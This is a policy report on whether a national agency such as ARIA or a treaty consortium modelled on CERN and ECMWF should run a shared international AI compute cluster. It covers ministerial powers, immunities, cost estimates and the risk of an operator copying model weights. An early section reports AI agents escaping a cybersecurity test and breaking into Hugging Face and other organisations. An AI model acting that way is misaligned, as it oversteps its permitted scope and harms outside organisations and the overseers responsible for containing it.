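# Who should run a neutral international AI compute cluster: a national research agency or a CERN-style consortium

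## What the facility would do and what its operator controls

A shared AI compute cluster is a proposed facility where several governments, and possibly competing companies, would use one large installation of computers for advanced AI research. Nobody has built one. The usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pool money for machines that none of them would buy alone. Writers on AI policy have used the comparison since 2017, mostly to argue about what such a facility should research and what it would cost. They have given much less thought to who would run it from day to day.

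A national research agency or a consortium could run the cluster. A national research agency is a public body that one state creates and funds to do or pay for research. A consortium is a body that several members fund and govern together, either as a treaty organisation, like CERN, or as a nonprofit under one country's law. There seems to be no published study that compares the two for this job, so any comparison has to start from what running the cluster involves.

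### The machines

An accelerator is a chip that performs very many multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. NVIDIA's B200 is one, and the company also sells it in pairs on a unit called the GB200 superchip. A compute cluster is a large number of accelerators connected by a network fast enough to let them work on one problem together. The need for a fast network limits how widely a cluster can be spread. In *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues warn that distributing the chips across all participating countries would badly degrade large training runs, and they allow at most five campuses. A shared facility therefore has to be built at one or a few sites, each subject to the courts and police of the state it is in and dependent on that state's power grid.

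A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer makes it in a training run, during which a cluster processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A workload is any job run on the cluster, such as a training run, an evaluation of a finished model, or a small experiment that takes an afternoon.

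### Why the question is live in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to call for outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between states.

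Governments took up parts of this within weeks. On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation and asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, secured support for a common text from governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews (2026), the developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency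 named no timetable or sanctions.

Neither account mentions a shared cluster. But testing with deep access has to run on someone's computers, and a company's rivals may not accept results from machines owned by the company or its home government. This is roughly the reason for proposing a neutral facility.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Most versions of the idea are called a "CERN for AI", but they differ more than the shared name suggests. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy traces the phrase to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who floated it at a 2017 summit in Geneva. Marcus and Anka Reuel later proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency for AI, with buy-in from governments, companies and academia. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the same label for the far more drastic idea of merging the frontier AI efforts into a single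 secure project. At Chatham House, CERN was presented as a model for depoliticised cooperation on research beyond any one country's means.

*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), a report by the American think tank RAND, distinguishes five concepts of such an organisation and notes that opinions on its form, function and even purpose have been inconsistent. The Simon Institute, which works on international AI governance, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. They include a public counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, European industrial policy and a joint project to build frontier models.

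The European Union adds to the confusion. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. One scheme the Commission has since launched, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), collects pledges. Donors such as Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind may contribute models, computing capacity, data and software licences, among other things, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. These contributions are useful to scientists, but they don't create a joint facility. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model, since CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money and answers to no single nation. CERN itself now does AI work, separately from these initiatives.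 In October 2026 it agreed with Mistral to build a model called Flare, which will learn from simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

A government that endorses a "CERN for AI" might mean an institute that inspects other developers' models or a laboratory that competes with those developers. An operator that suits one could be quite wrong for the other.

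### Four purposes

Joint safety research is the easiest purpose to agree on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, begins by observing that international cooperation is already common in AI research. One candidate for a shared programme is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the patterns inside a model do. Juijn and colleagues think that further progress in this field needs a great deal of compute. The sensitivity of the work depends on the model being studied. Researchers who use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, put little secret information on the machines. If they run the same experiment on a company's unreleased model, the company has to hand over the weights, or at least load them onto hardware that someone else administers.

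Testing rival companies' models takes less computing power than training them, because testers only run a finished model, so the facility could start small. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) suggests a pilot on the existing supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, with a fund that pays for compute to test frontier systems. Secrecy would be a bigger problem than in training, because several competitors' weights would pass through one building and some of the tests are sensitive too. A good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, contains information about cyberattacks. After the Hugging Face break-in, the operator would also have to show that it can keep a model inside the test environment.

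A facility could also try out methods for verifying agreements between states. If two governments promise not to run certain training jobs, each will want evidence about the other's clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a Prover, who operates a cluster and must show a Verifier that no undeclared workload ran on it. The proposed method supplies raw evidence of what the cluster computed, but it does not address clusters that nobody declared. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready for use. A shared cluster would be a sensible place to test the technical ones. A trial can be small and use dummy workloads with no commercial value. The list of weaknesses that the participants discover would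 be sensitive, because the same chips and network equipment probably run in their own data centres.

Training a frontier model would require a far larger undertaking. Juijn and colleagues estimate €30–35 billion over three years for 200,000 GB200 superchips (400,000 accelerators), 470 megawatts of computing equipment and 3,000 staff, and the Centre's later *Building CERN for AI* keeps that figure. They propose a European laboratory, while others have in mind a wider group of middle-sized states, which would gain access to more compute than they have now. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The paper proposes pooling infrastructure, data and even the first and most expensive stage of training. The argument from talent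 is weaker than it sounds, because the figure offered, that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, includes people who left their home countries long ago.

Enthusiasm for this purpose may be fading among the people who know it best. A co-author of one "CERN for AI" paper wrote in a comment on the blog Silicon Continent that they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort that competes directly with the frontier laboratories, though they still want Europe to build more compute. A joint training project also produces a new and very valuable set of weights, and the members have to decide who may take a copy home, a problem that the smaller purposes mostly avoid.

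### An invented facility

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Four states, A, B, C and D, pay 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the cost of a facility with 10,000 accelerators. The facility is in A, and three competing AI companies use it alongside researchers from the four states.

Juijn and colleagues publish the unit figures behind their estimate, so it's possible to scale the estimate down. Ten thousand accelerators equal 5,000 superchips, one fortieth of the number in their cluster.

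| Item | Unit figure from Juijn and colleagues | Invented facility |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | €65,000 per superchip | €325 million |
| Network between chips | 28 per cent on top within racks, 15 per cent between racks | €140 million |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €14 million per megawatt of computing equipment | €165 million |
| Energy, three years | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €22 million |
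| Staff, three years | €500,000 per person per year, for 75 people | €113 million |
| Other operations, three years | one fortieth of €1 billion | €25 million |
| Total | | €790 million |

The facility would cost about €800 million over three years, of which A would pay €320 million, B €200 million, C €160 million and D €120 million. The computing equipment would draw just under 12 megawatts. Juijn and colleagues estimate that cooling and other overheads add a quarter to that, which would bring the site to about 15 megawatts at full load.

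These are 2024 prices for one generation of chips, so the total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The energy figure uses the paper's unit price and its assumption of 80 per cent use. The paper's chart shows €1.5 billion for energy at full scale, while the same assumptions give about €0.9 billion, but energy is a small item either way. The staff figure is the least certain. It assumes 75 people, one fortieth of 3,000, but the need for guards, night shifts and a committee to examine workloads does not shrink in proportion to the number of chips. Doubling the staff would take the total to about €900 million.

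The four states could use the invented facility for safety research, testing and verification trials, but not to train a competitive frontier model. It would have been a serious cluster a few years ago, since Juijn and colleagues put the one that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 of NVIDIA's newer chips. It is also about the largest machine that a single EuroHPC site could have bought when they wrote. But it is an eighth the size of the 40,000-superchip campus that they considered enough to match the leading developers' projects in 2024, and those developers have kept building since.

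### Six roles

The institution has six roles, which different bodies can fill, although proposals tend to describe it as a single actor.

The funders, which in the example are the four states, pay for the facility. The owner, which might be a leasing company, holds legal title to the chips and the building. The host state is the country where the facility stands, and its law applies there except where a treaty overrides it. The operator employs the staff, holds administrator access and runs the machines. The council is the joint body on which the members sit and vote. The users are the people and companies whose workloads run on the machines.

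*CERN for AI* shows how easily one institution can become owner, operator and principal user at once. The institution that Juijn and colleagues describe buys the chips, employs the staff and conducts the research, and its leadership divides computing time among three to ten research programmes. That is reasonable, and probably efficient, for a laboratory with a mission of its own. It would be much less so if three outside competitors depended on the same leadership for their share of the machine. Juijn and colleagues address that situation only as a fallback. They suggest that the institution can rent its clusters to companies and academics if the research fails, but it would then be serving rival companies without having been designed to do so. Brundage's merger avoids the difficulty because companies that have joined one project no longer compete for the machine.

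Suppose the four states in the example ask A's national research agency to run the facility. A would then be the largest funder, the host state and, through its agency, the operator, and its scientists would be among the users. It would still provide only 40 per cent of the money and perhaps hold the same share of the votes. B, C and D could outvote A on every question that reaches the council and still be uneasy about what its agency does in the machine room.

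### What the operator can do

They have reason to be uneasy, because the operator employs both the administrators, whose accounts can inspect and change nearly everything on the machines, and the technicians who have the keys to the hall.

While a model runs, its weights and the user's data sit in the accelerators' memory, where an administrator can read them on an ordinary system. Some chips can encrypt this memory, which greatly limits this access but may not eliminate it, because the people who install the hardware and its low-level software are best placed to look for a way around the encryption.

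An administrator who can read a model's weights can copy them, and the company that owns the model might never know. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a network link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer it out of the building in under three minutes.

The operator can also stop a job, slow it down by moving it back in the queue or scheduling maintenance when it is due to run, or refuse a user by closing the account. A better design would not remove these powers, because an operator must be able to stop a workload at once to contain an agent that is breaking out of its test. Developers also promised in Paris, among other things, to provide ways of interrupting a model. However, the same power that protects the members from a runaway model would let the operator ruin a competitor's training run.

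The operator also normally keeps the logs of who ran what and who had access to which machine, so in a dispute the other members would be relying on evidence from the party they suspect. The same problem motivates the fingerprinting paper's distinction between Prover and Verifier.

A council can correct the misuse of some of these powers better than others. If the operator stops a company's job or closes its account, the company finds out within the hour and can complain, and the council can order the operator to restart the job. But the council cannot undo the copying of a model. To prevent copying, the members depend on technical barriers and the machine-room staff. It therefore matters who hires those staff, who can give them secret instructions, and which country's courts would try them if they took a drive out of the building.

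## A national research agency as operator

If A's research agency ran the facility, the other states would first want to know who held the administrator accounts, because a public body in charge of a supercomputer does not always employ the people who work on it. Japan's national research institute, RIKEN, operates the Fugaku supercomputer with its own staff. Other governments pay a university to run the machine. The University of Bristol, for example, runs Isambard-AI with money from the British government.

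At most national laboratories in the United States, the Department of Energy owns the site and the machines, and a contractor employs the staff. Oak Ridge, for example, is run by UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) describes how the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Argonne came to house some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, for work ranging from climate models to nuclear weapons simulations. Outside researchers can apply for time on Oak Ridge's machines through a programme called INCITE (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*).

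A government that uses a contractor can replace the operator without moving the machine. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory for more than sixty years, until the US Department of Energy put the contract out to competition after a series of security and management failures. If A's agency used a contractor, B, C and D could ask for a vote on each contract renewal. They would have no similar say over A's own civil servants. But A would still own the machine and write the contract.

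### ARIA and its ministers

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that has a high chance of failing but large benefits if it succeeds. It is a good test of the national-agency model because Parliament gave it unusual freedom. If foreign partners would be exposed under ARIA's rules, they would probably be more exposed under an ordinary agency's.

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA as a separate legal body that is not a servant or agent of the Crown. ARIA can do research itself or pay others to do it, inside or outside the UK, and it can borrow money, buy land, form companies and enter joint ventures. So it could probably agree to operate a shared facility without new legislation. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), made with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promises ARIA "maximum autonomy" over its choice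 of research and programmes.

Under the Act, the minister in charge of that department, the Secretary of State, still appoints the chair and the other non-executive board members, except for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who has a seat automatically. Non-executives must form a majority, and the minister can remove any of them except the Adviser on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. The chair appoints the executives, and the minister can block their appointment or remove them only for reasons of national security.

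The power in section 5 matters more for a compute facility. The minister can direct ARIA on how it carries out its functions when this seems "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. Under the section, the minister has no duty to consult anyone or publish the direction. The minister could presumably direct ARIA to refuse a user or stop a workload.

Under section 6, ARIA must give the minister any information requested in connection with the minister's functions towards the agency, even if ARIA owes someone a duty of confidence. The exceptions cover data-protection law and legal privilege, neither of which obviously protects model weights. A request for weights might not be connected closely enough with those functions, but a company could not rely solely on a confidentiality agreement with ARIA to keep its secrets from the minister.

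### From parliament to the machine room

The table shows the chain of authority under ARIA's rules, from the top down to the machines. The lowest levels are based on ARIA's existing test clusters because ARIA has no large facility of its own.

| Level | What it controls | Place for a foreign partner |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The yearly grant, and the Act itself | None |
| Secretary of State | Board appointments, conditions on grants, security directions, requests for information | None, apart from diplomacy |
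| Department | Monitoring of ARIA's spending and settlement of disputes with it | None |
| Board | The annual plan and the agency's appetite for risk | A seat, if the minister offers one |
| Chief executive | Day-to-day management and the proper use of public money | Rights under a contract |
| Programme director | The design and direction of a research programme | Consultation |
| Delivery company | Construction and operation of the test clusters | Rights under a contract |
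| System administrator | Accounts, logs and running jobs | Seconded staff, if the agency accepts them |

A foreign partner has no formal place at the top three levels, which hold the powers to override everyone below. At board level, further down, one of the department's directors general attended three of the four meetings as an observer, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). B, C and D could reasonably ask to send observers too.

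The other states would have a reason to object even if A's ministers never misused their powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses AI governance partly by non-domination, a standard from political theory that requires the people affected by a decision to be able to challenge, review and override it. The arrangement would fail that standard at the ministerial level because B, C and D would depend on A's goodwill, however well A behaved.

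### What ARIA has built so far

The closest ARIA has come to running a compute facility is the Scaling Inference Lab, a £50 million testbed for new AI hardware. It is meant to let start-ups demonstrate chips and networks that they cannot easily try inside the large closed systems of established companies. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a plan to build a new rack of machines every six months. Each rack would include one unproven technology and run AI models so that engineers could compare the whole system with commercial products. Partners must match ARIA's support with their own money or technical work.

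A separate company, CommonAI CIC, rather than ARIA itself, leads the Lab's delivery, including its operations, and selects the partners for future racks. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a British company that must serve a public purpose.) ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) records two payments to CommonAI in January 2026, totalling £6.3 million. In March ARIA also awarded contracts of about £2.0 million to Callosum, which makes software for running AI across different types of chip, and £3.5 million to AI Sequrity, which works on the security of AI hardware.

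The people with administrator access to the racks are therefore more likely to work for CommonAI or a partner than for ARIA. That is a sensible division of labour for a hardware testbed, but foreign partners in a shared facility would need to examine CommonAI's contract and staff as closely as ARIA's. ARIA's standard research agreement gives it a good deal of control over outside teams. A facility serving four states would need to replace the clause that requires a team to carry out its project "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes" (ARIA, 2024).

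The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS, is a better example of an experienced operator. It is a unit of ETH Zurich, a federal university, and its Alps machine has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, about as many as the invented facility, though a generation older. The Swiss parliament sets a four-year spending framework for the federal universities. Authority then passes through the government and the ETH Board, which oversees these universities, to ETH Zurich's president and the centre's director, whose staff run the machine. Being part of a university gives the centre some distance from ministers, but foreign states have no vote in how it is run.

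### The case for an agency

The case for a national agency starts from the claim that one already exists, with a legal identity, staff and a budget. CSCS and Oak Ridge also have machine halls and people who know how to run them. ARIA is an established agency but lacks that operating base. In March 2026 it had 86 staff, owned no land or buildings, and outsourced its computing. Its offices used 14,114 kilowatt-hours of electricity from September 2025 to March 2026, which the hypothetical facility would use in under an hour at full load. The facility would also need about 75 people, nearly as many as ARIA has now.

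ARIA's funding is also not fully secure. Under the DSIT agreement, Parliament votes the grant each year, and money that ARIA has not drawn by the end of the year normally lapses. ARIA spent £152.3 million in 2025–26, while the hypothetical facility would cost about €260 million a year, so even with foreign contributions it would be the agency's largest commitment by far. National programmes elsewhere have struggled to reach this scale. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the US pilot for a National AI Research Resource offered computing power equal to about 5,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for all the country's researchers.

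An existing agency is an advantage if it already runs large machines. If it only funds research, it would have to build an operating organization, which is most of what the members would have to do without the agency.

Supporters can also point out that an agency has a single accountable decision-maker, its chief executive, who can give night-shift staff the power to stop a dangerous workload. An agency can also buy things quickly. ARIA awarded both of its March contracts for the Lab without a competition.

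But ARIA's chief executive is accountable to the British Parliament for British public money. If the board tells the chief executive to do something inconsistent with that duty, the DSIT agreement requires the chief executive to refuse and to report the matter to the department and the minister, who may then settle it with a formal direction. Suppose the council told A's agency to give B's researchers access ahead of A's own. Under rules like ARIA's, the chief executive would have to consider whether this was a proper use of A's money, and A's minister might make the final decision, even though the chief executive would not be accountable to B.

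ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act also weakens public accountability. When the government proposed the exemption, it tried to withhold its supporting evidence. 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022) reports that the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, ruled against the department responsible. Experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) thought the released material confirmed that the government's case was weak.

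The exemption does not cover environmental information, and Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) describes ARIA's arguments over what that means. In response to a request about its climate-cooling programme, ARIA released project proposals after an internal review, and the Commissioner accepted that it probably held nothing more (ICO, *Advanced Research & Invention Agency*, 2026). The public might therefore learn how much power and water a facility under the same exemption used, but not whose workloads it had turned away.

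This secrecy is partly an attraction for companies, since a competitor could not use a freedom-of-information request to get details of their experiments from ARIA. But the department is subject to the freedom-of-information law and can release what it holds about ARIA. If the minister obtained a company's information under section 6, the company would depend on the law's ordinary exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, to keep it private.

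The strongest argument for a national research agency is its national security expertise. Foreign intelligence services would want to steal the model weights stored at the cluster, and a private nonprofit would find it hard to recruit people who know how those services work. ARIA must have a vetted security adviser and keep in regular contact with the government's security networks, and its board makes one executive responsible for security. The US national laboratories have protected weapons research for decades.

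This expertise protects B, C and D from outsiders but does much less to protect them from A, because the advisers would belong to the same networks that might want to see what the other members were doing. A might also refuse to explain its security decisions to partners who lacked clearance. The British rules openly put British interests first. ARIA must have regard to the desirability of benefiting the UK, and under the DSIT agreement it should pay particular attention to how intellectual property from its research will serve British prosperity and security. A state-run machine may also help a domestic company. In China, Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on supercomputers at the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory, according to Nagar and Eaves.

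### When the government changes its mind

The main objection to a national agency is that a new government can change the agency's purpose. Members of a shared facility would be planning for ten years or more, and the agency's home country would hold several elections in that time.

For example, a minister could change the priorities of the UK's AI institute without a vote in Parliament, because the institute was part of his department and had no founding Act. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2025, seven months after a change of government, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

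The change was smaller than it may seem, because the institute had worked on weapons and cyberattacks from the start and kept testing frontier models. ARIA, which signed a collaboration agreement with the institute in July 2025, still uses the institute's old name in its annual report. A partner that wanted joint tests for dangerous capabilities would have lost little, but one that had joined to study discrimination by AI systems could have lost its reason for taking part, without any say in the decision.

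A founding Act would make a sudden change harder, though perhaps not by much. ARIA's statutory functions are so broad that it could abandon AI without asking Parliament to amend them. The framework agreement is even easier to change. According to DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), the department published it in February 2023 and added a line about climate targets in April. That addition was harmless, but it shows that the department can revise the agreement within two months.

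The agency itself could also change its priorities. ARIA expects its programme directors to cut projects and move money at short notice, and it has already redirected parts of its Safeguarded AI programme, which works on mathematical guarantees for AI safety. This flexibility is useful in an agency that funds risky research, but it would be a serious fault in the operator of a cluster where other people's experiments run for months.

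### How an agency can bind itself

A could sign an international agreement promising to keep the facility open to all members and not to interfere with their workloads. The agreement would bind A even after a change of government, and could let B take A to arbitration. Its effect inside A would depend on A's constitution. British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has written it into domestic law, so without such a law ARIA would still have to obey a security direction that broke the UK's promise. The French and Dutch constitutions rank ratified treaties above ordinary statutes, which would give partners a better chance in those countries' courts. Research agencies often sign memoranda of understanding with each other, but these usually create no legal obligation.

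The members could also sign a contract with the agency itself. A court could then award damages if the agency closed an account without good reason. The contract would not bind the minister, and under English law a public body cannot use a contract to give up its statutory duties.

A statutory ring-fence is a law that reserves the facility's money or purpose, and ministers and officials cannot lawfully ignore it. ARIA already has a limited form of this protection. Ministers cannot use their power to dissolve the agency until February 2032, and after that they must consult ARIA and win votes in both Houses of Parliament. However, the Act allows ministers to make grants to ARIA but does not require them to, so the agency could survive with almost nothing to spend. A later Parliament could also repeal any British ring-fence with an ordinary majority.

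B, C and D would also do better to keep legal title to the accelerators they pay for and lend them to the agency. If ministers dissolve ARIA, they can transfer its property to themselves or to anyone else, and they do not have to compensate people who lose out. Keeping title would not stop A from seizing the accelerators, but A would then be taking another state's property rather than reorganising one of its own agencies.

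ARIA's rules set no nationality requirement for board members, so foreign members are possible. They would learn about problems early and could argue against a bad decision, but they could do little more. The minister would appoint them and could dismiss them, and the framework agreement requires every member to act in ARIA's best interests, so they could not vote on instructions from B. If the minister issued a security direction, the whole board would have to comply, even members who had voted against it. A joint council above the agency would raise different questions, which are better discussed with voting rules.

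A committee might be more useful than a seat on the board. ARIA can delegate any of its functions to a committee made up entirely of outsiders. In principle, people nominated by all four states could decide which workloads run, with no change to the Act. ARIA could also accept seconded staff from B, C and D, so that A's employees never had sole access to the administrator accounts. But ARIA sets the terms of the delegation and the secondments, and could presumably withdraw both unless a contract prevented it.

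An external audit right would let inspectors chosen by the members examine the facility's records. The UK's state auditor already audits ARIA's accounts and can demand relevant documents from bodies that ARIA pays, but an audit of spending would not show whether an administrator had copied a model. The members' inspectors would need access to the machine logs, and should preferably receive a copy of each entry as the system writes it, so that the operator could not edit their copy later. A security direction might still require the agency to keep them out. The members could agree in advance that any refusal of access suspends their payments and entitles every user to remove its models. In the invented facility, B, C and D pay 60 per cent of the costs, so turning the inspectors away would be expensive for A.

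## Treaty organisations and nonprofits as consortium operators

States that do not want A's agency to hold the administrator accounts might ask for a "CERN-style consortium nonprofit" instead. The phrase combines two legal forms. States created CERN by treaty, and it has rights against its members' governments, including those of its host countries. It makes no profit, but it isn't a nonprofit under any country's law. A consortium nonprofit is an association or company registered under one country's law, and it has roughly the same rights against that country's government as any other registered charity or club.

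The table compares treaty organisations with nonprofits. The treaty column is based on CERN and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a treaty organisation that runs a supercomputer and gives its members a share of the computing time.

| | Treaty organisation | Consortium nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Comes from the treaty and holds in every member state | Comes from registration in one country |
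| Search of the premises | Police need the director-general's consent | Police normally need a warrant |
| Lawsuits | Immunity in national courts, with arbitration instead | Anyone with a claim can use the ordinary courts |
| Tax | No direct taxes | Whatever relief national law gives to nonprofits |
| Employment | The organisation's own staff rules | The labour law of the country where staff work |
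| Liability | Members cover any deficit if the organisation closes | Members usually owe only what they promised to pay |
| Companies as members | No | Yes, if the statutes allow it |
| Dissolution | On conditions that the treaty sets | By a vote of the members or a court order |

### Police, courts and staff

Under CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), no public official may enter the organisation's premises without the consent of its director-general, though firefighters may assume they have it. Governments, courts and legislatures may not seize its property. The Protocol also protects all documents that CERN holds, "in whatever form". This would arguably include a company's model weights while they were on the organisation's machines. The drafters presumably weren't thinking of AI models, however, so a treaty for the facility should mention weights explicitly.

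CERN's staff have immunity from legal process for acts within their duties, and member states must respect this even for their own citizens. If the intelligence service of member state A asked an administrator for a copy of a rival's model, she could refuse without fear of prosecution in A. A's courts could still try her if she stole the model herself, because theft is not part of her duties. The director-general is harder to prosecute because he or she has diplomatic immunity, which only the council can waive.

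Both organisations' rules make a large exception by letting a member state take precautionary measures in the interest of its security. CERN's members must first try to agree on those measures with the organisation, unless there is no time, but ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004) does not require consultation. A could invoke a clause like this in a dispute over a dangerous model. The other states should ask for wording that lets A stop a workload in an emergency but never lets it copy weights or read the logs. They should also check A's separate agreement with the organisation, since at CERN the host agreement prevails over the Protocol if the two conflict.

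Immunity puts users at a disadvantage because they can't sue the operator in an ordinary court. CERN must put an arbitration clause in its written contracts. ECMWF must also accept arbitration over loss or damage it causes outside a contract, if the injured party asks for it. A company whose model had leaked would want the same right, and would want the arbitrator to have access to the logs.

If a nonprofit in country A ran the cluster, A's ministers would not appoint its board. But A's police could still search the machine hall, its courts could order the nonprofit to hand over data, and its security laws would bind the staff. Registering the nonprofit in country B would not help much while the machines stayed in A.

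According to ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol*, immunity exists so that no member's law takes precedence over the others' and no state profits by taxing money that other states contributed. A 20 per cent sales tax on the invented facility's €325 million of chips would bring A €65 million, of which B, C and D would have paid €39 million.

### What CERN's members agreed to

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. The activities it permits are chiefly running laboratories for research on high-energy particles. Every member state must accept an amendment in writing before it takes effect, so a new government in one country could not redirect CERN the way the British technology secretary redirected the AI Safety Institute.

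The Convention also bars CERN from "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Neither rule would transfer easily to the facility. Testing whether a model can break into a power station's computers involves much the same work whether a safety institute or an army requests it, so the treaty would have to define forbidden work partly by who commissions it and who receives the results.

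A duty to publish everything would drive companies away and spread dangerous test material. The operator could instead publish its own research on safety methods and leave users in control of their weights and data. Some duty to publish would still be worth keeping, because members would gain little from steering research whose results everyone receives.

CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. The council revises the scale every three years, and it can cap any member's share or reduce a poorer member's. A state that joins late pays towards what the others have already built, and the other members' contributions fall accordingly. The budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of it. In the invented facility, A pays twice that proportion, which would give it more financial leverage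 than any CERN member has, even if all members had the same formal rights.

Treaty funding is also less secure than it may appear. A CERN member can give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, unless the council has set a minimum period for a programme the member takes part in. The Centre for Future Generations says that members commit to financing CERN for at least seven years, but the clause in CERN's Convention only prevented withdrawal during the Convention's first seven years, which ended in 1961. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later came back.

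CERN's Convention requires it to dissolve if it has fewer than five members. The hypothetical facility has four members, so its founders could not copy that clause.

### The weather centre's supercomputer

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) resembles the proposed facility more closely than CERN does. Its convention came into force in November 1975, and it now has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states, which have agreements with the centre but are not full members. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 578 staff, with 305 at its headquarters in Reading, England, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna, where the supercomputer is. Users submit about 900,000 jobs a day. In 2025 the centre began issuing daily forecasts from machine-learning models alongside those from its physics-based system.

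The members have put the head office and the machine in different countries, with a separate host agreement for each. The four states could do the same, with the director in B and the machine in A. Then at least some of the leadership would live outside A's jurisdiction.

The *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) forbids the centre to reserve posts for one country's nationals and forbids its staff to take instructions from any government. National agencies can second people to the centre, where they work under the director-general. The council chooses the auditors. The Turkish Court of Accounts audited the 2025 accounts, and Türkiye hosts none of the centre's three sites.

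The members have also agreed how to divide the supercomputer's capacity. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025), the centre makes at least 25 per cent available to member states free of charge and uses the rest for its own forecasts and research. Up to a tenth of the members' share goes to "special projects", most of which the council approves. The centre awards a fifth of that tenth and gives priority to new applicants. It then divides the remainder of the members' share among the states, 35 per cent equally and 65 per cent in proportion to what each state pays.

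If the four states applied this formula to the whole invented facility, they would set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators for joint projects and divide the other 9,000.

| State | Share of the cost | Accelerators (rounded) | Share of the 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 3,128 | 34.8% |
| B | 25% | 2,250 | 25.0% |
| C | 20% | 1,958 | 21.8% |
| D | 15% | 1,665 | 18.5% |

A would give up about an eighth of the capacity that its money would otherwise buy, and D would gain almost a quarter. That seems a reasonable trade for A if it wants smaller states to join. A might be less happy with the voting rule. The Convention sets no special majority for deciding how much of the machine the members receive, so a simple majority is apparently enough, with one vote per state.

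Some of the details suit weather research better than AI. Members should spread their use evenly over the year, and at very busy times the centre may limit a state to twice its monthly share. For D that limit would be about 3,330 accelerators, plenty for testing models but awkward for a large training run. The members have already treated AI hardware differently. When the centre bought accelerators for machine learning in 2024, it kept half, gave a quarter to member states for their own use and put a quarter into a joint pilot project.

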